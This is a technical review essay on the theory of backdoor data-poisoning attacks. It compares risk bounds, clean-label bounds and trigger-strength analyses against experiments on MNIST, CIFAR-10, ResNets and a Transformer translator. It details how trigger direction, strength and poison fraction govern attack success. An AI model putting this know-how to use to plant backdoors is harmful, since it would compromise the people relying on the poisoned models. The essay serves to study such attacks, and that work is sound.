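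*Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had proposed slightly earlier that triggered data should lie far from clean data. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, the hypothesis is that a good attack should change the model's predictions as little as possible, which favours triggered inputs in regions where clean ones are rare. The hypothesis does not predict how effective a particular attack will be, which the risk bounds were meant to do.

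### Success up to a constant

Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the number of training examples n grows, both R_clean and R_trig stay within a constant multiple of a clean model's risk on clean data. For Gaussian data and a trigger in the lowest-variance direction, they show that the attack succeeds if α² is at least c₂ ln n and fails if it is at most c₁ ln n. The required trigger length therefore grows as √(ln n), so going from 5,000 examples to 50,000 raises it by only about 13%. In the proof c₂ is at least 16 times c₁, so the length that guarantees success is at least four times the length below which the attack fails. A 13% change would be hard to see inside that gap, and none of their experiments varies n.

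If the clean data do not vary in some direction, h and g are both zero in that direction and, by the theorem, a trigger of any length succeeds. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why triggers that people cannot see can work.

Peinemann and colleagues object that the constant in this definition may be very large. If a clean model's risk is 0.5% and the constant is 100, an attack with a triggered risk of 50% still counts as successful. The proof introduces a large constant because R_trig can be as much as 1/q times R_mix, which is a factor of 1,000 at a poison fraction q of 0.1%.

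The objection holds for experiments. At any finite n some constant fits, so no measured error can show that an attack fails the definition. It has less force against the limit itself, because if the clean risk goes to zero, so does every fixed multiple of it. But getting close to the limit may take a great deal of data. Wang and colleagues quote n^(−2/(p+2)) as a typical rate for flexible methods such as nearest neighbours, where p is the number of input dimensions. With p = 2, offsetting a constant of 100 takes 10,000 times as much data. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, halving the risk takes 2³⁹³ times as much. The theory also lets x be a network's internal representation, whose effective dimension may be much lower, but nobody has shown that ordinary benchmarks are near the limit.

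The success results also assume that the learner does about as well on the poisoned mixture as it would on clean data. This is plausible for methods that can fit almost any pattern, but a linear classifier may be unable to fit both the clean data and the poison, in which case the theorem does not apply.

### The two-dimensional test

The closest match between theory and experiment is a simulation. Wang and colleagues drew 100 training points from two Gaussian clouds, centred at (−3, 0) for class 1 and (3, 0) for the target class, with variance 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. A fifth of the points were poisoned. They tried triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles, trained a kernel smoother (which averages the labels of nearby training points) and measured its errors on 1,000 test inputs. They repeated the experiment 20 times.

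Longer triggers reduced both the clean error and the triggered error. The triggered error varied a lot with the angle and was lowest at 90°, straight up the vertical axis, as predicted. This result is more impressive than it looks because the vertical trigger did better than the 180° trigger without moving points toward the target class. At length 5, the 180° trigger moves class-1 points to an average position of (2, 0), where a classifier that splits the plane halfway between the means would already label about 88% of them as the target.

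But 90° is both the low-variance direction and perpendicular to the line between the class means, and the simulation doesn't show which property matters. Tilting the clouds so that the narrow axis was no longer perpendicular to that line would separate the two explanations. The upper-bound theorem also doesn't apply at 0° or 45°, where it would require triggers at least 24 and 17 units long, respectively.

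The experiment tests only the direction of each effect, because the plots compare the measured errors with a clean model's error and not with the bounds. For the vertical trigger, one can calculate the upper bound on the triggered risk. Even with R_mix set to zero, it is 3.6 at length 1, 1.4 at length 3 and 0.39 at length 5. A bound above 1 excludes nothing, so only the bound for the longest trigger is informative. An intermediate step in the proof gives tighter values of 1.7, 0.36 and 0.08, so some of the looseness comes from simplifying the final formula.

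### Patches on MNIST and CIFAR-10

To test trigger size on real images, Wang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data with a patch in the lower-right corner, two pixels square on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. They varied the patch's pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. Their results for a ResNet were:

| Pixel value | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean accuracy | 82% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
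| MNIST, accuracy on triggered inputs | 72% | 91% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 82% | 81% | 87% | 90% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy on triggered inputs | 51% | 62% | 80% | 87% | 99% |

"Accuracy on triggered inputs" means agreement with the attacker's label. As the theory predicts, both kinds of accuracy rise with the pixel value, apart from a one-point dip. This again tests only the direction of an effect.

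The MNIST result fits poorly with the part of the theory about directions without variance. The corner pixels of the digits are always dark, so h is zero for a patch of any brightness, and the upper bound reduces to R_mix/q. If brightness still matters, it must act through R_mix. The theory does not specify how R_mix depends on the trigger, and the success theorem assumes that R_mix stays close to the clean model's risk. A trained network apparently has difficulty learning from a corner pixel value of 1, even though no clean digit has that value there. The theorem still holds for unlimited data, but it does not describe this network.

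The CIFAR-10 trigger is a problem because the patch replaces the original pixels instead of adding to them. An average CIFAR-10 pixel is near the middle of the scale, so a patch with value 1, which is almost black, usually changes the picture more than a patch with value 30. If the description of the experiment is accurate, the trigger that worked best was typically the shortest one in the theory's sense. Perhaps nearly black corners are common in photographs and uniform dark grey ones are rarer. That would fit the idea that density matters, but the experiment was meant to test length.

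To study the direction of the trigger, Wang and colleagues compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18: the corner patch; WaNet, which warps the image slightly; and two adaptive attacks whose triggers differ between training and testing. For each input dimension, they divided the change the trigger makes by the standard deviation. The three newer attacks made larger relative changes than the patch in low-variance dimensions, which Wang and colleagues took as confirmation that these attacks are more effective.

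This is weak evidence. Dividing by the standard deviation automatically inflates changes in low-variance dimensions. The comparison includes no success rates, and the patch had already reached 99% in the experiment on size, which leaves little room for another attack to do better. The theorems also don't cover warping, because it doesn't add a fixed vector. Single pixels are not eigenvectors, since neighbouring pixels vary together. A much more direct test is to place triggers along the eigenvectors and train on each, as Flynn and colleagues later did with a ResNet-18.

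### Dividing by a small poison fraction

Wang and colleagues also varied the poison fraction on MNIST from 0.1% to 99%, with a patch of pixel value 5. Substituting their error rates for the risks gives an estimate of the first term of the upper bound, R_mix/q. The last two columns below are calculated from the measured errors.

| Poison fraction q | Clean error | Triggered error | Error on the mixture | Mixture error ÷ q |
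|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.011 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.021 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.010 | 0.02 |

A risk of 0.02 on the poisoned mixture gives a bound of 0.4 at a poison fraction of 5% and a vacuous 2.0 at 1%. The bound stays above 1 throughout the range of interest, from 0.1% to 1%, where accuracy on triggered inputs climbs from 41% to 92%. At 5% the bound rules out some error rates, but the attack already works almost perfectly and the bound is 20 times the measured error.

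More measurements would not help, because this comparison cannot fail. The error on the mixture, R_mix, is (1 − q) times the clean error plus q times the triggered error, so dividing it by q always gives at least the triggered error. A test would need a value for R_mix from a source other than measurement, such as a proven learning rate with known constants.

The experiment supports the claim about direction. More poison improved accuracy on triggered inputs, while clean accuracy stayed at 98% up to a poison fraction of 50%, then fell to 91% at a fraction of 95% and to 42% at 99%. Almost any theory of backdoors would predict these trends. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when the poison fraction shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but they suspect the answer depends on both the data and the learning method.

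### Generated images and translations

Another theorem extends the result about directions without variance to generative models. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. They trained the model to draw MNIST digits on request and added an eleventh class, "10", whose training images were sevens with a square patch in the corner. The mean squared error between generated and intended images was below 0.01 for both the new class and the original ten. Whether this is a backdoor is debatable, since the model simply learned one more class.

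The other illustration is a Transformer that translates text. The attacker used the word "Brunson" as the trigger to make a chosen word appear in the translation. The chosen word appeared in over 96% of cases, while BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, fell by 0.3%. Wang and colleagues give no poison fraction for either experiment. Both experiments show that an attack exists, but neither tests a bound or compares trigger directions.

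### A bound for attacks that keep the labels

The mixture above relabels its poisoned examples, so it does not describe clean-label attacks. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove separate bounds for these attacks in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*. Here π is the poisoned share of the target class, the only class the attacker alters.

Their bound on the clean error is (4 − 2π)/(1 − π) times the error on the poisoned training set, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 means poisoning 10% of one class, so π is 0.1 and the multiplier is about 4.2. If a network fits its training data perfectly, the first term is zero, but the other terms grow with the network's width and depth. For a width of 100, a depth of 10 and 50,000 images, the largest remaining term is about 16 times an unspecified constant.

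The bound on the triggered error contains the average training loss divided by π. Dividing by 0.1 is much better than dividing by the poison fraction of 0.01, though another unspecified constant multiplies the result. The bound is small only if the trigger meets three conditions:

- It hides the true class from a network trained on clean data, so that the poisoned network has to rely on the trigger to get the label right.
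- It looks much the same on images of different classes.
- The response that poisoning adds to the network is nearly the same for the trigger alone as for an image carrying it. Yu and colleagues show that this can hold when the trigger is a "shortcut", a pattern so simple that even a linear classifier could separate the altered images from the rest.

Yu and colleagues used these conditions to build a trigger that combines adversarial noise, which fools a clean network, with a shortcut pattern in the upper left corner. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and no pixel changed by more than 16/255, the trigger's success rate was 93% on a ResNet-18, 91% on a VGG-16 and 90% on a wide ResNet. Clean accuracy fell by one or two points. On the ResNet-18, the success rate was 86% with 0.6% of the data poisoned, 93% with 1% and 94% with 2%. These averages over three runs show that the method works, but they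 provide little evidence about the 1/π term because the success rate is already levelling off.

To check the theorem, Yu and colleagues compared several kinds of trigger, all at a 1% poison fraction. For the first condition, they measured how much each trigger raised a clean network's loss (higher is better). For the third, they measured a small network's loss when separating triggered from untriggered images (lower is better).

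| Trigger | Largest pixel change | Clean network's loss | Separation loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16/255 | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Adversarial noise | 16/255 | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% |
| Shortcut | 16/255 | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% |
| Combined | 16/255 | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% |
| Random noise | 32/255 | 6.28 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| Adversarial noise | 32/255 | 16.38 | 0.35 | 80% |
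| Combined | 32/255 | 14.65 | 0.0001 | 99% |

At the smaller limit, triggers that did well on only one of the two measures mostly failed, while the combined trigger did well on both and succeeded. This is decent support for the conditions, and more specific than finding that bigger triggers work better. It doesn't test the bound's value, which Yu and colleagues never compare with these success rates. At the larger limit, plain random noise did as well as the purpose-built trigger. Adversarial noise reached 80% success even though it varied a lot between images, and Yu and colleagues accept that an attack can work without meeting the similarity condition. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows that the conditions are enough for a small bound, not that an attack needs them.

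Yu and colleagues describe 10% as the lowest possible success rate, so these rates include images from the target class. Excluding those images lowers the 93% only to about 92%, but it lowers the 12% for random noise to about 2%.

### Room for a backdoor

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask whether a given type of classifier can be backdoored. They define memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate regions, outside the clean data, to which classifiers of that type can assign any combination of labels while labelling the clean data correctly. A successful attack exists if this capacity is at least one, counting only regions that the attacker's triggers can reach. If it is zero, no attack can succeed, where success is defined to require that the classifier fit the clean and poisoned training examples without error.

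Both cases occur with linear classifiers. Suppose the inputs have d dimensions but the clean data occupy only s of them, as with digit images whose corners are always dark. The capacity is then at least d − s, and a trigger in an unused direction works. These unused directions correspond to Wang and colleagues' directions without variance. With enough unused dimensions, even a random trigger works, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the clean data lie. If the clean data fill a convex region in every dimension and the dividing plane passes through the origin, the capacity is zero.

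These theorems state the amount of poison as a number of examples, not as a fraction of the training set. For a linear classifier, on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples are enough, where ε is the tolerated failure rate on triggered inputs and δ is the chance of an unlucky draw. This number doesn't depend on how many clean examples there are, so an attacker who has planted enough poison keeps the backdoor however much clean data the learner adds. The poison fraction can therefore shrink towards zero, the case that Wang and colleagues leave open.

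For MNIST-sized inputs and a 5% failure rate, d/ε is about 15,700, or a quarter of the training set, again times an unspecified constant. The number is so large partly because the guarantee covers every classifier that fits the training data perfectly, including the worst one for the attacker. The one-example theorem of Peinemann and colleagues shows that this number is not a minimum, so an attack that succeeded with far fewer examples would not contradict Manoj and Blum.

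Manoj and Blum's experiments on MNIST test a different theorem from the same paper, under which a learner can use adversarial training either to obtain a model that resists the backdoor or to detect that the data are corrupt. Adversarial training means training on images altered, within a set limit, to make the network misclassify them. For each of the ten target digits, they trained a small convolutional network for two epochs at poison fractions of 0%, 5%, 15%, 20% and 30%, using an X in the top left corner as the trigger.

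With ordinary training, the attack succeeded 100% of the time at every poison fraction above zero, and the error on clean test digits stayed at 1–2%. With adversarial training, the attack succeeded at most 2% of the time at poison fractions up to 20%, and at most 6% at 30%. The robust training error, which is the share of training images that a permitted alteration could make the network misclassify, rose with the amount of poison, for example from 9% without poison to 41% at a fraction of 30% when the target digit was 0. A learner could treat such a rise as a warning, as the theorem suggests.

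None of the trials measures memorisation capacity or changes the number of unused dimensions. The smallest amount of poison tested is about 3,000 images, and with ordinary training the attack already succeeds completely at that amount, so the trials cannot show how many poisoned examples an attacker needs.

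## When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

Manoj and Blum used the same X in training as at test time, whereas Flynn and colleagues hold the test trigger fixed and vary only the training trigger. Their theory makes three predictions:

- Clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger.
- Attack success peaks at a finite training strength and then declines.
- At any given strength, the most damaging trigger lies along the lowest-variance direction of the clean data.

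### Three images per dimension

Classical statistics assumes that the number of training examples, n, is much larger than the number of input dimensions, p. For the airplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10, p is 3,072 and n is about 9,600, so there are about three images per dimension. A classifier trained on so few images picks up many chance patterns. Flynn and colleagues account for these patterns in their theory by letting p and n grow together at a fixed ratio κ = p/n, which is 0.32 for these images.

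The clean data are the two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with a shared covariance matrix Σ, and all the poisoned examples come from the class at −μ. Training finds the weights w that minimise the average loss plus a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of w. The loss may be logistic or squared, and the squared loss pulls every score towards its label, +1 or −1.

Loureiro and colleagues proved in 2021 that in this limit the trained weights behave like a Gaussian random vector. Five numbers determine its mean and spread, and they can be found by solving five equations numerically. Flynn and colleagues apply that theorem to poisoned data, extending an analysis by Flynn and Granziol that covered the squared loss and clean data with equal variance in every direction.

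Two properties of the weights matter most. The benign alignment, h_μ = μ·w, measures how strongly the classifier responds to the difference between the classes. The trigger alignment, h_v = v·w, measures its response to the trigger. If σ is the standard deviation of the score within a class, then

clean accuracy = Φ(h_μ ÷ σ)

attack success rate = Φ((α_test h_v − h_μ) ÷ σ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

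The main results also assume that the trigger is nearly orthogonal to the line between the class means, even after multiplication by powers of Σ. In high dimensions, this holds for almost any random direction. It is plausible for a corner patch, because the patch is not designed to resemble a class such as automobiles.

### Deriving the peak

For the squared loss, the trigger alignment has a simple form:

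h_v(α) = Aα ÷ (B + Cα²)

with A = qb(1 + 2(1 − q)a), B = 1 + a and C = qb(1 + (1 − q)a). Here a measures how easily the classifier can pick up the difference between the classes, and b how easily it can pick up the trigger. Neither depends on α or q. The derivative is

h_v′(α) = A(B − Cα²) ÷ (B + Cα²)²

which is positive while Cα² is less than B and negative afterwards. There is therefore a single peak, at

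α* = √(B ÷ C) = √((1 + a) ÷ (qb(1 + (1 − q)a))).

When q is small, the two factors containing a almost cancel, leaving α* ≈ 1/√(qb), which is off by less than 3% at q = 5%. The peak's location scales as q^(−1/2), so an attacker with a quarter of the poison needs a training trigger twice as strong to reach it. The peak's height shrinks roughly as q^(1/2). Seddik and Seddik's law for linear models has the same exponent of −1/2, but it describes the strength needed for a given success rate when both triggers grow together.

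The table shows an example with a = 1 and b = 20, chosen to put the first peak near a strength of 1.

| Training strength α | h_v, q = 5% | h_v, q = 1.25% | Score added by a matched trigger (αh_v), q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.46 |

When the training trigger is very faint, the poisoned examples look like ordinary airplanes with the wrong label. A stronger trigger lets the classifier fit those labels by increasing its weight along v. When the trigger is strong, a small weight is enough. Training pulls the score of a poisoned airplane towards 1, the airplane contributes about −h_μ, and the trigger contributes αh_v. The weight along v therefore only has to be about (1 + h_μ)/α, and doubling α halves it. The formula has exactly this limit, which barely depends on the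 poison fraction, so the two middle columns meet at a strength of 8.

If v is an eigenvector of Σ with variance s², then 1/b equals s² plus a term from the penalty, and the peak comes where qα², the squared trigger strength weighted by the share of poison, is about equal to 1/b. With a weak penalty, the peak is at a trigger strength of about 4.5 clean standard deviations when q = 5% and 10 when q = 1%. For a patch, 1/b is roughly the variance in the patch's brightness that the rest of the image doesn't predict. Neighbouring pixels predict a corner quite well, so a patch there can be an effective trigger even though corner brightness varies a lot between photographs.

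Attack success peaks slightly before the trigger alignment does, because h_μ is still rising. In the example above, with σ held constant and a test trigger of 0.5, the peak is at 0.96 instead of 1.01. When the training trigger is extremely strong, h_v approaches zero and the attack success rate falls to Φ(−h_μ/σ), the error rate on images with no trigger, which is the clean-model baseline.

There is no such formula for the logistic loss. Once the classifier labels a poisoned example correctly with a wide margin, that example hardly affects the weights. Flynn and colleagues prove that the trigger alignment then falls at least as fast as (log α)/α, up to a constant, and therefore has a maximum at some finite strength. They don't prove that the logistic curve has only one peak. Locating the peak requires solving the five equations numerically.

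### Why clean accuracy rises

Faintly marked airplanes labelled "automobile" act as label noise and pull the classifier away from the true difference between the classes. As the trigger gets stronger, the classifier can use it to fit those labels, and the harm to ordinary images shrinks. For the squared loss, to leading order, h_μ rises with α towards the value it would have if training ignored the poisoned examples. At q = 5%, the formulas imply a total rise of 6% to 11%.

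A linear classifier's accuracy depends on the ratio of h_μ to σ. A larger h_μ alone isn't enough, because multiplying all the weights by 1.1 increases h_μ but changes no decision. With unlimited data and a strong trigger, h_μ and σ grow in proportion, so clean accuracy stays flat. With limited data, σ also includes noise from chance patterns in the training set, which Flynn and colleagues call the noise floor. If h_μ grows while this noise stays the same, the ratio improves.

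Using the means and covariance of the CIFAR-10 images, they calculate that the noise floor accounts for 19.7% of σ², the class difference for 79.9%, and the trigger for less than half a per cent. With those shares, a 10% rise in h_μ raises the ratio by only 1.8%, which would take a classifier from 80% accuracy to about 80.4%. The estimate is rough because it combines the squared-loss formula with shares calculated for the logistic loss. The noise probably also falls as the poison becomes easier to fit, which would add to the gain. Still, the predicted effect looks small. At 80% accuracy on 2,400 test images, the standard error for a single model is 0.8 points, so one run at each strength would not reliably show the rise.

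The noise floor is the least tested part of the theory. The 19.7% comes from solving the five equations, not from measuring trained classifiers, and the paper gives the poison fraction behind it as 5% in one place and 10% in another. Varying the number of training images would be an obvious test, because the gain in clean accuracy should shrink as n grows. Flynn and colleagues vary κ from 0.2 to 1.1 in calculated curves, but every experiment on photographs uses the same training-set size. For the logistic loss, they prove where the weights end up with unlimited data and that a single training step from there on the poisoned data would lower h_μ, but they don't prove that clean accuracy rises at every step.

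### Surrogates beside photographs

Flynn and colleagues pooled all 12,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, used 80% of them for training, and poisoned about 480 airplanes. Their trigger adds to the existing colour values in a two-by-two-pixel block in the top-left corner, as the theory assumes. At the main test strength of 0.5, it raises each of the block's twelve values by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried 20 training strengths from 0 to 1.5, with 25 runs at each.

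The first set of results comes from logistic regression on Gaussian surrogates, with the same number of examples as the real data. Flynn and colleagues plot clean accuracy, attack success and both alignments beside curves calculated from the five equations. The estimated means and covariance and the chosen q and λ completely determine those curves, so nobody could tune them to match the peak. The surrogate results follow the curves closely, which confirms that the derivation is sound and that a theorem about infinitely large problems is accurate at 3,072 dimensions.

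The second set repeats the experiment with the actual photographs. As before, clean accuracy rises throughout the sweep and attack success peaks. Flynn and colleagues report a close match with both the surrogate and the theory. Only the data changed, so the match is direct evidence that the Gaussian assumption introduces little error here. Plotting the alignments h_μ and h_v separately makes the test stricter, because errors in the two could cancel in the attack success rate.

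This comparison is far more demanding than the ones Wang and colleagues made between their bounds and experiments. Almost anyone would expect a longer trigger to improve an attack, whereas the results on photographs could easily have shown a steady rise, or a peak at twice the predicted strength. The sweep also includes a training strength of zero, which controls for relabelling.

The closeness of the match is a visual judgement, because Flynn and colleagues give no numerical measure of it or of the peak's height. Their shaded bands show the mean plus or minus one standard deviation across runs. With 25 independent runs, the standard error of the mean is a fifth of the standard deviation, so two points with overlapping bands can still differ clearly. The tested strengths are about 0.08 apart, which limits how precisely the sweep can locate a peak. For logistic regression, the bands can't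 reflect different starting weights, because the penalised loss has only one minimum.

A subtler problem is that the covariance matrix was estimated from only three images per dimension, which exaggerates how much the variance differs between directions. If the true variance were the same in every direction, the estimates would range from about 0.2 to 2.5 times the true value. The surrogate and the theoretical curve both use the estimated matrix, so their agreement can't reveal this error. Only comparing the curve with results on the photographs can, and that match was apparently still good.

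The biggest gap is that all the experiments on photographs use a poison fraction q of 5%, so the q^(−1/2) law for the peak has not been tested on real images. Computing time can't explain this omission, since the logistic-regression sweeps took well under an hour on an ordinary processor. Flynn and colleagues vary q from 0 to 0.5 only on synthetic data with the squared loss. There the theory makes another odd prediction, that more poison can reduce the trigger alignment when the training trigger is very strong.

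The law matters in practice because pixels have a limited range. A two-by-two patch has a maximum strength of √12, or about 3.5, which it reaches by turning black pixels white. If the peak is at 1 when q is 5%, it moves beyond that maximum once q drops below about 0.4%. An attacker with so little poison could not reach the declining part of the curve with this patch, so a stronger training trigger would always be better.

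### The same shape in a ResNet-18

The third set of results comes from a ResNet-18 trained for 50 epochs on the same two classes, with the same patch, poison fraction and test strength. Each of the 25 runs used a new split between training and test images. As the training trigger got stronger, clean accuracy again rose, while attack success peaked and then fell.

The agreement for the network is only qualitative, because no theoretical curve exists for it and a peak anywhere in the sweep would have been consistent with the theory. The ResNet curves are also weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, since Flynn and colleagues present them at the start of the paper as the observations that motivated the theory. They repeated the sweep at several other test strengths, for both the network and logistic regression, to check that the shape didn't depend on the choice of 0.5, but they didn't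 check whether the last hidden layer's response to the trigger shrinks beyond the peak, as h_v does in the linear model.

### Scanning the eigenvectors

In the squared-loss formula, the trigger's direction affects h_v only through b, and a larger b gives a larger h_v at every training strength. b is largest along the eigenvector of Σ with the smallest eigenvalue, because weight along a higher-variance direction adds more noise to the score of every clean image, which raises the loss. Wang and colleagues had already identified this direction, but their bounds could rank two directions only if the variances differed more than 16-fold, while the squared-loss formula can rank any two directions whose variances differ.

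To test this on the ResNet, Flynn and colleagues chose 20 eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from the smallest eigenvalue to the largest. They used each as the trigger, with a strength of 0.5 in both training and testing, and averaged 25 runs per eigenvector. The attack worked best along the low-variance directions.

Only the direction of the trigger changes, while its length, the amount of poison and the network stay the same. But eigenvectors of photographs differ in more than their variance. Those with small eigenvalues are fine, rapidly alternating patterns, which a convolutional network might learn easily for reasons unrelated to variance. Adding random amounts of one fine pattern to all the training images could separate the two explanations. This would raise the variance along the pattern without changing how it looks, and the theory predicts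 that the pattern would then become a worse trigger.

The high-variance end of the scan has a second problem. Overall brightness probably differs between airplanes and automobiles, so a trigger along that eigenvector may push even an unpoisoned classifier towards one class. The eigenvector's arbitrary sign determines which one. Flynn and colleagues describe no unpoisoned control for the individual directions, so it's hard to say how much this affects the scan.

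### Fixed and matched test triggers

Many experiments, including Wang and colleagues' test of patch brightness, have found that stronger triggers make better attacks. These results don't contradict the peak predicted by the theory if the test trigger grows along with the training trigger. A matched trigger adds αh_v = Aα²/(B + Cα²) to the score, and this amount rises steadily towards A/C as α grows. In the last column of the worked example, it climbs from 0.29 to 1.46 while h_v itself rises and then falls.

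Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, had already measured both patterns. They trained a ResNet-18 on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, using a square patch whose opacity they varied separately in training and testing. The attack success rates were:

| Training opacity | Test opacity fixed at 0.3 | Test opacity equal to training opacity |
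|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| 0.3 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.4 | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 20.8% | 100.0% |
| 0.8 | 14.4% | 100.0% |
| 0.9 | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| 1.0 | 10.3% | 100.0% |

Failed attacks score about 10%, which suggests that the count includes images of the target class. The faint test trigger therefore has essentially no effect at a training opacity of 1.0. Clean accuracy tended to be lower with weaker training triggers, as Flynn and colleagues later predicted, though the differences were below two points. These results show that the peak isn't confined to two classes. They also make the shape of the curve less surprising, although Flynn and colleagues don't cite them.

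Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, meaning that a network trained on strong triggers fails to respond to weak ones. In their measurements, after a correction for the target-class images, a backdoor trained at an opacity between 0.6 and 1.0 works half the time when the test opacity is 50–54% of the training opacity. The linear theory also predicts a fixed proportion when the training trigger is strong. With the squared loss it is h_μ/(1 + h_μ), which is a third in the worked example and approaches a half when the classes are easy to separate. In both cases the classifier's boundary seems to lie between images with no trigger and images with the full training trigger, so it moves past the fixed test trigger as the training trigger gets stronger.

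Lin and colleagues conclude that attack success peaks when the training trigger roughly matches the test trigger, whereas in the linear theory the test trigger has little influence on where the peak falls. In the worked example with σ held constant, raising the test strength from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the peak only from 0.79 to 0.96. Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results seem to fit the linear theory better. For the square patch, a training opacity of 0.3 was best at test opacities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For a faint picture of Hello Kitty laid over the whole image, the best training opacity was 0.07 at test opacities from 0.05 to 0.1, and 0.1 at test opacities from 0.15 to 0.25. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the grid of opacities is coarse and many of the success rates are close to 100%. A finer sweep with repeated runs and a lower poison fraction could settle the question.

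An attacker who doesn't know how strong the test trigger will be can also mix training strengths. When Lin and colleagues combined training opacities of 0.1 and 1.0, the lowest success rate across their range of test opacities was 92.8%, compared with 10.6% for the best single training opacity. The mechanism that Flynn and colleagues describe plausibly explains this. Strongly marked examples soon stop influencing the weights because the classifier already fits them, but it must still learn a large response to the trigger to fit the faintly marked ones. The theorems, however, cover only poison with a single trigger strength.

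## How trigger strength trades against poison fraction

Flynn and colleagues hold the test trigger fixed and vary the training trigger, while Seddik and Seddik study an attacker who uses the same trigger in training and at test time. For each source-class poison fraction π, they find the smallest trigger strength α that reaches a chosen attack success rate, which they call the budget curve. When poison is scarce, the curve is a power law in π, with an exponent of −1/2 for a linear model and −1/4 with feature learning.

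### A linear score with one squared term

The model is a single "quadratic neuron":

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The model assigns an input to the source class if its score is positive and to the target class if it is negative. The neuron squares the input's component along the feature direction u and multiplies the result by β/2. If β is zero, the model is an ordinary linear classifier.

Seddik and Seddik fix u, then choose w, β and c to minimise the squared loss on unlimited data from a poisoned Gaussian mixture. With u fixed, the score is linear in w, β and c, so solving a small system of linear equations gives their best values. These values determine the exact clean accuracy and attack success for any poison fraction and trigger strength.

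The two regimes differ only in the squared term. The linear regime sets β to zero. The feature-learning regime trains β and sets u to Σ⁻¹v/T, the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger relative to the noise. As before, T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) converts trigger strength into units of within-class noise, so a trigger of strength α has length A = αT in those units.

Dropping the squared term is a reasonable way to approximate lazy training, because a feature direction that stays at its random starting point in a high-dimensional space barely overlaps with the trigger. In MNIST's 784 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 1/28 of the maximum, so the squared term barely responds to the trigger.

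### Where the exponents come from

Assume the trigger is orthogonal to the difference between the classes, after rescaling for noise. Let t be an input's position along the trigger, in noise units. On clean data t averages zero in both classes, so a clean model ignores it. The poisoned examples have t ≈ A and carry the target label, and they make up π/2 of the training set. They create a correlation between t and the label that is proportional to πA. Least squares responds with a weight on t of about

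−πA(1 + 2S²) ÷ (2(1 + S²)),

where S is again the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between the classes. A triggered test input also has t ≈ A, so the weight changes its score by an amount proportional to πA². An attacker who wants the same success with less poison has to keep πA² constant, and α therefore grows as π^(−1/2).

The squared term works the same way, except that its input is t². This averages 1 on clean data and 1 + A² on poisoned data, so the correlation with the label is proportional to πA². To first order in π,

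β = −πA²(1 + 2S²) ÷ (2(1 + S²)).

A triggered test input has t² ≈ A², so the squared term changes its score by an amount proportional to πA⁴. Keeping πA⁴ constant gives α ∝ π^(−1/4). The trigger's length appears to the fourth power because the detector's weight and the strength of its response each scale with the length squared. The squared term exceeds the linear one once the trigger is longer than √2 noise units, and is 4.5 times as large at three noise units.

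These first-order expressions would grow without limit, but the real response levels off. For small π and long triggers, the success rates are

linear: Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · πA²/(πA² + 2))

feature learning: Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4))

Both start at the clean model's error rate, Φ(−S), and approach the same ceiling, Φ((1 + S²)/S). Squared loss pulls the average score of the poisoned examples towards −1 but not past it, and noise along the line between the classes leaves some triggered inputs with positive scores. With S = 1.5, the ceiling is 98.5%. Feature learning doesn't raise the ceiling, but it lets a much weaker trigger get close to it.

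At π = 0.01 and S = 1.5, a 60% success rate requires a trigger 13.5 noise units long against the linear model and 4.4 against the feature learner. The ratio of these lengths grows as π^(−1/4) and reaches ten when π is about 0.0001. Seddik and Seddik therefore warn that security audits based on linear models can overestimate the trigger strength an attacker needs.

The derivation also implies a prediction that they don't test. When poison is rare and the trigger is long, subtracting the trigger from a test image should activate the backdoor about as well as adding it, because a squared response is the same for t = A and t = −A. In the linear model, subtracting the trigger instead pushes the image away from the target class. Anyone could check this on an already trained network, and the result would reveal more about the mechanism than another curve of success rates.

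### The slopes over the range tested

The power laws are limits for very small π, but the experiments go up to π = 0.36, more than a third of the source class. As π falls from there to 0.01, the exact formulas at S = 1.5 give increases in the required strength that differ noticeably from those of the power laws:

| Regime | Power law | Exact formula, 60% success | Exact formula, 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
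| Linear | 6.0 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| Feature learning | 2.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

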